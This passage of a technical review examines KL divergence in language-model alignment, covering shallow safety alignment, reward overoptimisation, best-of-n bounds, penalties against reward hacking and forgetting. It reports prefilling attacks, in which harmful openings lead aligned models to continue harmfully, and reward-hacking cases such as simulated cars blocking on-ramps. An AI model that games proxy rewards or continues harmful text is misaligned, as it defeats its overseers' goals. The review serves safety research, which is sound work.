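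Behavioural tests supported the KL curve. The chat models began with a stock refusal phrase on more than 96 percent of the harmful instructions. When the researchers put such a phrase at the start of the base models' responses, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma. So the base models could continue a refusal without safety training. When a response began with a long enough harmful opening, the aligned models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

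Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama chat model further, using 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. This greatly raised KL at the later tokens of harmful answers. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the share of responses that ended up harmful fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model also resisted other attacks better, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

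In this experiment, higher KL at later tokens was associated with greater robustness. But training a model to refuse after a harmful opening will almost inevitably raise KL on harmful openings, so the experiment doesn't show that raising KL at later tokens in other ways would also improve robustness.

### Why the first tokens change most

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data offer little reason to change the later tokens. People writing example responses don't normally start with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come after it. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, adds that the signal distinguishing the better response in preference data is often concentrated in its early tokens.

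*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain why training mostly changes the tokens that start a refusal. In SFT, the gradient that raises a target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of its reply, the gradient is 0.99. A few words into the refusal, the base model may already give the next token a probability of 0.99, so the gradient is only 0.01. Training changes these later tokens little because the base model already tends to produce them once the refusal has begun.

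They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO, assuming that after some position the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. The squared size of the matrix that links logits to probabilities is then below 2ε, so a sufficiently gentle training run barely changes the probabilities after that position.

This assumption is much stronger than their measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The squared size of that matrix cannot exceed 0.25 for any set of probabilities, so the 2ε limit adds information only when p is above 0.875. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their data support only a weaker form of the assumption. The mechanism is still plausible, since the push at p = 0.5 is about half as strong as at the start, and an average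 of 0.5 can include many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that penalises expected harm. The choice of a token affects this penalty only if it changes the finished response's expected harm. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and its first token determines which. The first token then accounts for all of the outcome's variance of 0.25. Later tokens contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, because they can't change the outcome.

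Young calls the variance resolved at each position its "harm information" and shows that, when the harm penalty is weak, the KL at a position is at most proportional to that position's harm information. The derivation balances harm against KL separately at each position, but real networks use the same weights for all positions, so an update aimed at the first token can also change the fiftieth.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, that early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive gradient from more terms of the loss. This explanation would apply to any training on text, so it fits the early peak after training on mathematics.

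Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of a response in different orders, which helps to separate the effect of generation order from that of position in the text. *A2D* (2025) measured per-token KL for two such models and found that it was high in the earliest steps and soon fell, whichever order they used. So the change seems to be concentrated in the tokens the model generates first, even when they aren't at the start of the response.

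### Does KL at later tokens show that alignment is deep?

A model trained to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer must differ from its base model at later tokens. If the base model has a 1 percent chance of switching at a given token and the trained model has a 50 percent chance, the reverse KL at that token is at least 1.6 nats. Near-zero KL throughout the later part of a harmful answer is therefore good evidence that training did not teach the model to switch to a refusal there.

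High KL at later tokens does not show that training has made safety deeper, because many other changes also raise it. Suppose one kind of training raises the probability of an opening refusal from 1 to 99 percent and changes nothing else. The KL is 4.5 nats at the first token and zero afterwards. Another kind only makes the model write in numbered lists, with a KL of 0.1 nats at each of 300 tokens. The second change has a total KL of 30 nats, nearly all of it after the first token, but no effect on safety.

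Several papers nevertheless treat the curve as a measure of depth. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) presents a method that adjusts responses while the model is running. It reports a KL close to 8 at later positions and around 5 elsewhere, and concludes that the method produces deep alignment.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its training method rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. KL from the base model was high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. The low KL on general prompts makes it unlikely that training changed the model's style across all subjects. But the method begins by teaching the model a fixed pattern for harmful requests, in which it assesses the request, identifies and explains the danger, refuses, and offers something safer.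 A new pattern of that length would keep KL high throughout responses to safety prompts even if the model could not recover from a harmful start.

The average KL at each position includes only the responses long enough to reach it, so the curve can rise even when KL doesn't rise within any response. Suppose half the responses have 100 tokens with a KL of 0 at each, and half have 1,000 tokens with a KL of 0.1 nats at each. The average is 0.05 nats for the first 100 tokens and 0.1 after that. Averaging over the same set of long responses at every position would avoid this.

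Tests of the reasoning itself provide better support for SAVeR². The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a safe-reasoning benchmark rose from 24.6 to 77.9 out of 100. This shows an effect beyond the opening words, but not that the model can recover after a harmful opening.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that format alone can spread KL. Its system prompt tells a model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to make the right decision in conversations where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The paper compares the original model, the original model with the new prompt, and the trained model with the new prompt.

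Both set-ups with the new prompt differed sharply from the original at the first token and stayed different throughout the response. For one of them, the weights hadn't changed at all. Yet the two differed greatly in safety, as these average rates of safe responses show for the version with two possible decisions:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
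| New prompt, no training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| New prompt and training | 90.4% | 93.4% |

Comparing the two set-ups that share the prompt shows the effect of training more clearly. The KL between them was spread over the early part of the response, peaked near the point where the trained model normally writes its decision, and then declined. Ma and colleagues conclude that training changed the whole assessment phase.

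However, they measured KL on the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The 30th token of such a reply is part of an ordinary answer, even if the trained model would still be assessing the request at its own 30th token. The curve shows that training affected more than the first few positions of this text, but measuring KL on responses in the new format would better test which phase changed.

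Much of the KL at any position may have little to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a student model to match a safer teacher. It takes the tokens on which the two models diverge and sorts them by role. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0 percent of these tokens and 48.3 percent of the KL. The rest of the KL, more than half, came from function words, style tokens and other tokens that weren't safety-critical.

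*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token from the effect of its position. From the mean KL of each kind of token, it subtracts the average KL at the positions where that token appears. If "Sorry" has a mean KL of 3 nats and the average at its usual positions is 2.5 nats, only 0.5 nats is specific to the word.

### Testing depth directly

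A signed measure is more informative than KL. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calculates how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the paper's own method. Unlike KL, this number can't rise because harmful text has become more likely. But it can rise even if the model would still express the same harmful content in different words.

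Researchers can avoid that problem by grading outcomes. Both models finish the same partial response many times, and a grader counts the safe endings. Suppose the KL over the rest of the response is 5 nats and the safe share rises from 50 to 60 percent. The change in safety accounts for 0.02 nats, and the rest comes from differences among safe endings or among harmful ones.

In a behavioural test of this kind, Ma and colleagues set the decision to "refuse", added the beginning of a harmful reply, and let the model continue. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model held up well after short harmful beginnings and weakened gradually as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. When the decision was set to "comply" instead, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained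 ones stayed far safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

A test of whether a model recovers from a harmful opening can miss failures later in the response. Lyu and colleagues trained a Llama chat model to recover from harmful openings, following the approach of Qi and colleagues. The model gave a harmful continuation 3.8 percent of the time when 25 tokens of harmful text were placed at the start of the response, and 18.4 percent of the time when the same amount was placed in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is an incomplete goal, and that models should be able to recover at any point in a response. A KL curve measured only on harmful answers would not cover these mixed responses.

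Activations can provide evidence that output KL misses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into partly written responses and read the model's activations there. A simple classifier on these activations could tell harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5 percent accuracy, and the two became easier to separate as the response went on. So a chat model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the text as harmful. Running the same classifier on the base model would help show whether safety training created this representation or it was already there after pretraining.

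## Does the same KL mean the same thing under different training methods?

Even on the same prompts, two methods that move a model by the same KL can improve it by very different amounts. This matters because researchers often treat KL as a budget and prefer the method that gains more reward at the same KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for this preference, which is that researchers take a small KL to mean the model has kept most of its original abilities.

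### Reward rises with KL, then falls

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Overoptimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the responses get worse. Measuring true quality with human raters would have required too many labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

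They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change how likely each response is, so it has a KL from the reference model too. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

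- Best-of-n: d(α − β d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and a larger β means that overoptimisation sets in sooner. (β has nothing to do here with the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times that KL. The second formula can't hold very close to the reference model, because its slope there is infinite.

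Within one method, KL worked well as a scale. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

The same KL did not mean the same thing across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. A developer who found the best stopping point for best-of-n, in nats, and applied it to reinforcement learning would stop much too early.

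### Where the extra KL goes

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Some changes to a model raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. For a single prompt, KL splits exactly into two parts:

KL(trained ‖ reference) = KL between the two models' distributions of reward + average KL among responses with equal reward

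Best-of-n leaves the second part at zero because it selects responses only by their score, but nothing in reinforcement learning keeps it there. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. The smallest KL that can raise the average reward by two standard deviations is then 2 nats. If a training run achieves the same rise but also changes the formatting, at 0.1 nats for each of 100 tokens, its total KL is 12 nats, even though the average reward and the part of the change that matters for it are the same.

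KL does put a ceiling on the gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain in average reward ≤ σ √(2 KL)

The proof starts from a general inequality, which for any t > 0 limits the gain to KL/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2 KL)/σ minimizes this limit and gives the square root. For a given KL, the limit depends only on the reference model's rewards, so no algorithm can exceed it. But a large KL doesn't guarantee any gain, and a model can be 100 nats from the reference without having gained anything.

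The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. This makes sense, since some changes to the model add to KL without affecting the proxy score. Still, reinforcement learning at first took a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, though its gold score later peaked higher. The proxy score is a better measure of how much a method has optimized the reward, but it can't replace KL as a measure of how far the model has moved, because it wouldn't reflect the formatting change in the example.

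In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

How much KL is safe also depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models against an ordinary proxy reward model, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model ended up with high KL and poor performance. The paper then fine-tuned the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, and found that training against this version needed no KL penalty.

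### The best-of-n formula

To put best-of-n on the same plot as reinforcement learning, researchers usually calculate its KL from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same reward and that each response is very improbable. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n responses, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

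Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL of best-of-n sampling is in general only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-16 almost always returns that answer, so its KL is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. At n = 64 the true KL has hardly changed, but the formula gives 3.17.

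The error is small when samples rarely repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. Long answers to open questions rarely repeat, but short factual answers often do. With Gemma 9B and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already noticeably overstated the KL at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses the reference model's probability for the chosen response, and it closely matched the true KL in their examples. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact only if there are infinitely many possible responses and rewards vary continuously, so for real language models it is at best a very good approximation.

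Gao and colleagues used this formula, so they may have overstated the KL of best-of-n. Correcting any overstatement would widen the gap with reinforcement learning.

Mroueh derives similar bounds for other divergences. The table gives their values, with the highest possible win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the reward prefers the best-of-n response to a single response from the reference model:

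| n | Win rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 12.2 | 7.26 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 58.8 | 31.3 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 992 | 499 | 0.99 |

Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,000 roughly triples the reverse KL, multiplies the forward KL by about 80, and raises total variation by only about a quarter.

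Best-of-n nearly achieves the highest win rate possible for a given reverse KL. At 1.84 nats, its win rate and the best achievable one are both about 94.1 percent. Sampling until a response passes a fixed reward threshold reaches 92.0 percent at the same KL. So even two methods that only select among the reference model's own responses can have slightly different win rates at equal KL.

### Training on preference pairs

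In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO (quadratic) and SLiC (hinge). They tried seven penalty strengths for each combination of model size and method, then used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

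Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data, and got worse as their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference than the larger models did at the same penalty strengths, and performed worse. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO did, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation. The KL a run reaches therefore depends on the loss and the size of the model as well as the penalty strength.

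The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hump is common to all these methods, but weak evidence for any particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a correction that discourages long summaries, because DPO tends to exploit length. The correction changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't remove the hump, and at low KL the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. They got a similar hump when they replaced reverse KL with an approximation of forward KL.

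### How much KL can the preference data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should stay reliable further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues saw this, but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

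√( min(log M, K) )

While K is below log M, a larger budget helps. Once K passes log M, the data can't support any more gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. (The full version reduces M to allow for comparisons irrelevant to a given prompt.) Log M grows slowly as data is added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it, which supports about twice the KL and 1.4 times the gain.

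Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to √log M to separate the two. Tests with the larger proxies, however, favoured √log M.

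The law also held when they reweighted the sampled responses according to their proxy scores, as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But they didn't train any language models against the proxies. Both procedures choose among the reference model's own responses, so none of their KL comes from changes unrelated to reward, as some does in real training. Log M is therefore a better guide to how the KL budget should grow with data than to how many nats a training run should stop at.

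### When a tiny KL allows a huge reward

Mroueh's ceiling fails if the reward has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one response in a million contains a strange string to which the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 100,000, while all other responses score about zero. If training makes the string appear in one response in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 100 with a KL of only 0.006 nats, even though the other 999 responses are no better than before.

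*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and KL arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, these models may be no better than the reference in true quality. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality indefinitely.

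Current reward models seem to fall in the safer, light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models scores too highly. Using the best sequence in one percent of responses would require a KL of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They caution that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

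Chi-squared reacts very differently to the strange string. Its value in that example is about 1, which is 170 times the KL. For any score, the rise in its average is at most

(standard deviation under the reference model) × √(chi-squared)

and here the standard deviation is about 100, so the limit is almost exactly the rise that occurred. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for chi-squared penalties on similar grounds. A reward model learns from the reference model's responses, and chi-squared measures how far its accuracy there carries over to the trained model.

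### Choices and their consequences

For an agent that acts over many steps, researchers must also choose what the divergence compares. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes two options. A penalty on the action distribution compares the actions that two policies (rules for choosing actions, such as trained models) choose in the same situation. A penalty on the occupancy measure compares how often the policies end up in each situation and, optionally, which action they take there.

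Two policies that make similar choices at each step can still end up in different states, because small differences add up. Suppose a certain mistake puts an agent in a bad state permanently. The reference policy makes this mistake with probability 0.1 percent at each step, and the trained policy with probability 1 percent. The KL between their choices is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the reference policy is in the bad state in 10 percent of runs and the trained policy in 63 percent.

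The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole response counts as one action and the model has no influence over which prompts arrive. The distinction returns when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, since its earlier actions then affect its later inputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared between occupancy measures to derive a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. With both gains in standard deviations under that policy,

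true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) ]

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain and chi-squared are both 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give this kind of guarantee in general. The bound is hard to use in practice because developers can't observe the true reward, so they rarely know r.

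They tested the penalties in five environments where optimising a plausible proxy leads to bad results. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys; without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic flowing. A pandemic simulator's proxy leaves out the political consequences of decisions, and an insulin controller's proxy gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth environment is ordinary RLHF with a large and a small reward model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), at the best penalty strength for each method.

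| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
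| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For the insulin controller, what the penalty compared mattered far more than which divergence it used. Policies with an action penalty did no better than the reference, because giving slightly less insulin each time was enough to push glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato gridworld. In RLHF, its advantage over KL was 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs are too few to establish that it is better for chatbots.

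The Laidlaw results also make every penalty look somewhat better than it is, since picking the best strength requires knowing the true reward. Nobody can calculate an occupancy divergence directly in environments this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart and estimated the divergence from its output. This adds an error that action penalties don't have.

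### When no penalty strength works

Avoiding a collapse is easier than finding the best policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, took three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe reference policy, one trained on the faulty proxy, which exploits it, and one trained on the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty strength λ would make

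proxy reward − λ × (occupancy divergence from the reference policy)

highest for the policy trained on the true reward. There may be no such λ. Suppose the proxy gives the safe policy 10, the desired one 14 and the exploiting one 20, and the last two are at distances 2 and 3 from the reference. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2, and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 6.

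The experiment used ten training runs per gridworld and turned the learned values into policies in two ways. "Softmax" gives better actions higher probabilities, while "mostly greedy" takes the best action except for 5 percent random choices. The table gives the share of runs in which some λ worked:

| Policy type and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
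|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, no strength worked. Elsewhere, the strength that worked could differ from run to run, so a single setting might still fail.

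Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies but did not train any with the penalty. Training could have produced a fourth policy that beats the reference without matching the desired one. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this kind of improvement, so the two results are compatible. The large effect of policy type also suggests that the exact percentages depend on how each policy treats rare actions.

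The quality of the reference policy also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a divergence penalty needs a good enough reference policy or proxy to get close to the best true reward, and that weakening the penalty to allow more improvement also allows more exploitation. If the desired behaviour is far from the reference policy's, a distance penalty will count against it whichever divergence the developer chooses.

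## Which distance best predicts what a model forgets?

Developers who keep a model close to its reference usually hope to limit exploitation of the reward and preserve the model's old abilities. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during training on a new task catastrophic forgetting, and they usually measure it as a drop in accuracy on tests unrelated to that task.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared several distances as predictors of forgetting. Forward KL, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted it best. Such a predictor would be convenient, because developers always have those prompts.

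### The same new skill with different losses

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. They used both SFT and GRPO for each task. The SFT examples for mathematics and chemistry were correct responses from stronger models. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They measured what the model had forgotten using six benchmarks, which covered areas such as common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding.

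A badly chosen learning rate can make either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) appear to cause severe forgetting, so the comparison used each method's Pareto frontier, drawn from dozens of models trained with different settings. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier tasks stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same contrast when tested on opening and closing drawers. Larger size didn't prevent forgetting, since Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost some of their old abilities after SFT on chemistry.

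Across the language models, a fitted quadratic function of forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Ranking the distances on a toy task

Comparing many distances takes hundreds of training runs, so the experiment used a small three-layer network. In the toy task, ParityMNIST, the network is shown a handwritten digit, and any label of the same parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the correct labels are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, much as an open question has many good answers. The network was first trained on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. It was then trained on digits alone, and forgetting was measured by how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

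GRPO rewarded any label of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another picked at random from two labels for each parity. Varying the learning rate and training length, and including checkpoints from partway through training, gave about 500 results per method. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each distance fitted the forgetting:

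| Distance | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2, weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm, weights | 0.58 |
| L2 between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2, activations | 0.55 |
| L1, activations | 0.52 |
| L1, weights | 0.34 |

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The output distances are all measured on digits, the new task's inputs. The table doesn't include plain Euclidean weight distance, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would predict forgetting. Update sparsity has no score because the sparsity disappeared when the models were trained in float32.

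The ranking comes entirely from the toy task, and forward KL's lead may partly reflect how SFT behaves there. Suppose the network starts with 20 percent on each even digit, and SFT teaches it to answer 0. As its confidence in 0 rises from 96 to 99.96 percent, total variation rises only from 0.76 to 0.80 and reverse KL from 1.39 to 1.61 nats. Forward KL rises from 2.08 to 5.76 nats, because the network gives the other correct labels less and less probability. If this extra training continues to damage the network's performance on clothing, only forward KL would clearly reflect it. The distances might rank differently on a language task with different kinds of change.

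### Changing the labels and keeping the algorithm

If forgetting depends on how far the outputs move, SFT should forget little when its labels require only a small move. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with "oracle" labels. For each picture, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed those for labels of the wrong parity, and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

Suppose that, when given a 4, the starting network assigns a probability of 18 percent to each even digit and 2 percent to each odd digit. The oracle then assigns 20 percent to each even digit, which gives it a reverse KL of 0.11 nats from the starting network. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.71 nats.

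SFT on the oracle labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between new and old accuracy, but forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both. In this task, the final output distribution mattered more than the algorithm that produced it. But the oracle labels also require a smaller change in total variation and L2 distance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for staying close in outputs than for KL in particular.

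*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple linear classifier to explain how training on correct labels could do harm. When several labels are equally correct, a preference among them is a matter of style. Fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disturb predictions learned earlier. With this classifier, reinforcement learning avoids the problem if it starts with no preference among the correct labels and follows exact gradients.

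### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model with the smallest reverse KL from its starting point. Let p be the starting model's distribution for one prompt, S the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

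KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S and rescaled) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, so the closest q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. If the model starts out correct a quarter of the time, the distance to this q is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers produces exactly this distribution, and a policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1 moves the model towards it. Repeating the two steps leads to the closest perfect model.

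The proof assumes an exponential family of models that includes a perfect one, and neural networks generally do not form such a family. It also uses reverse KL, while the best predictor in the table was forward KL. The theorem therefore gives a reason why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model, but doesn't explain why staying close on one task protects another.

An experiment on the chemistry questions supports the claim about sampling. Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own responses and makes wrong ones less likely. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that trains only on the model's own correct responses and another that learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT, in both forgetting and KL. So the difference in forgetting seems to come from training on the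 model's own responses. This may not always be enough to avoid forgetting, since *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models also required large pretrained models and low-rank adapters.

### The Fisher puzzle

Fisher distance predicted forgetting less well than a measure taken on digits, with an R² of 0.58 against 0.96. This is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, the clothing pictures. For small steps, half the squared Fisher distance approximates the KL on those pictures, so it should predict lost accuracy on clothing better than a measure of how much the outputs changed on digits.

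The researchers did not test why, so these explanations are inferences. The steps may have been too large for the Fisher matrix, which describes sensitivity only at the starting point. The learning rates in the sweep spanned a factor of more than 300. Another possible explanation is that the researchers kept only the diagonal of the matrix. The paper doesn't say whether they did, but the full matrix would have nearly 290 billion entries even for this small network.

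*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) shows that the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can be a poor approximation of the full matrix. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional, the diagonal scored only about 0.09 against the full matrix. The identity matrix, which treats all weights alike as Euclidean distance does, scored 0.01. Protecting the old task with the diagonal reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but the full matrix worked better. If the experiments used the empirical Fisher, that could have added further error.

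How forgetting was scored could also matter. Accuracy changes only when a picture's most likely label changes. It also stops falling once it reaches chance, while Fisher distance can keep growing.

Measuring KL directly on the clothing pictures would help distinguish these explanations. If it predicted forgetting almost perfectly, the problem would be the Fisher approximation. If it predicted forgetting poorly, that would show that even an exact measure of output change on the old task doesn't predict lost accuracy well.

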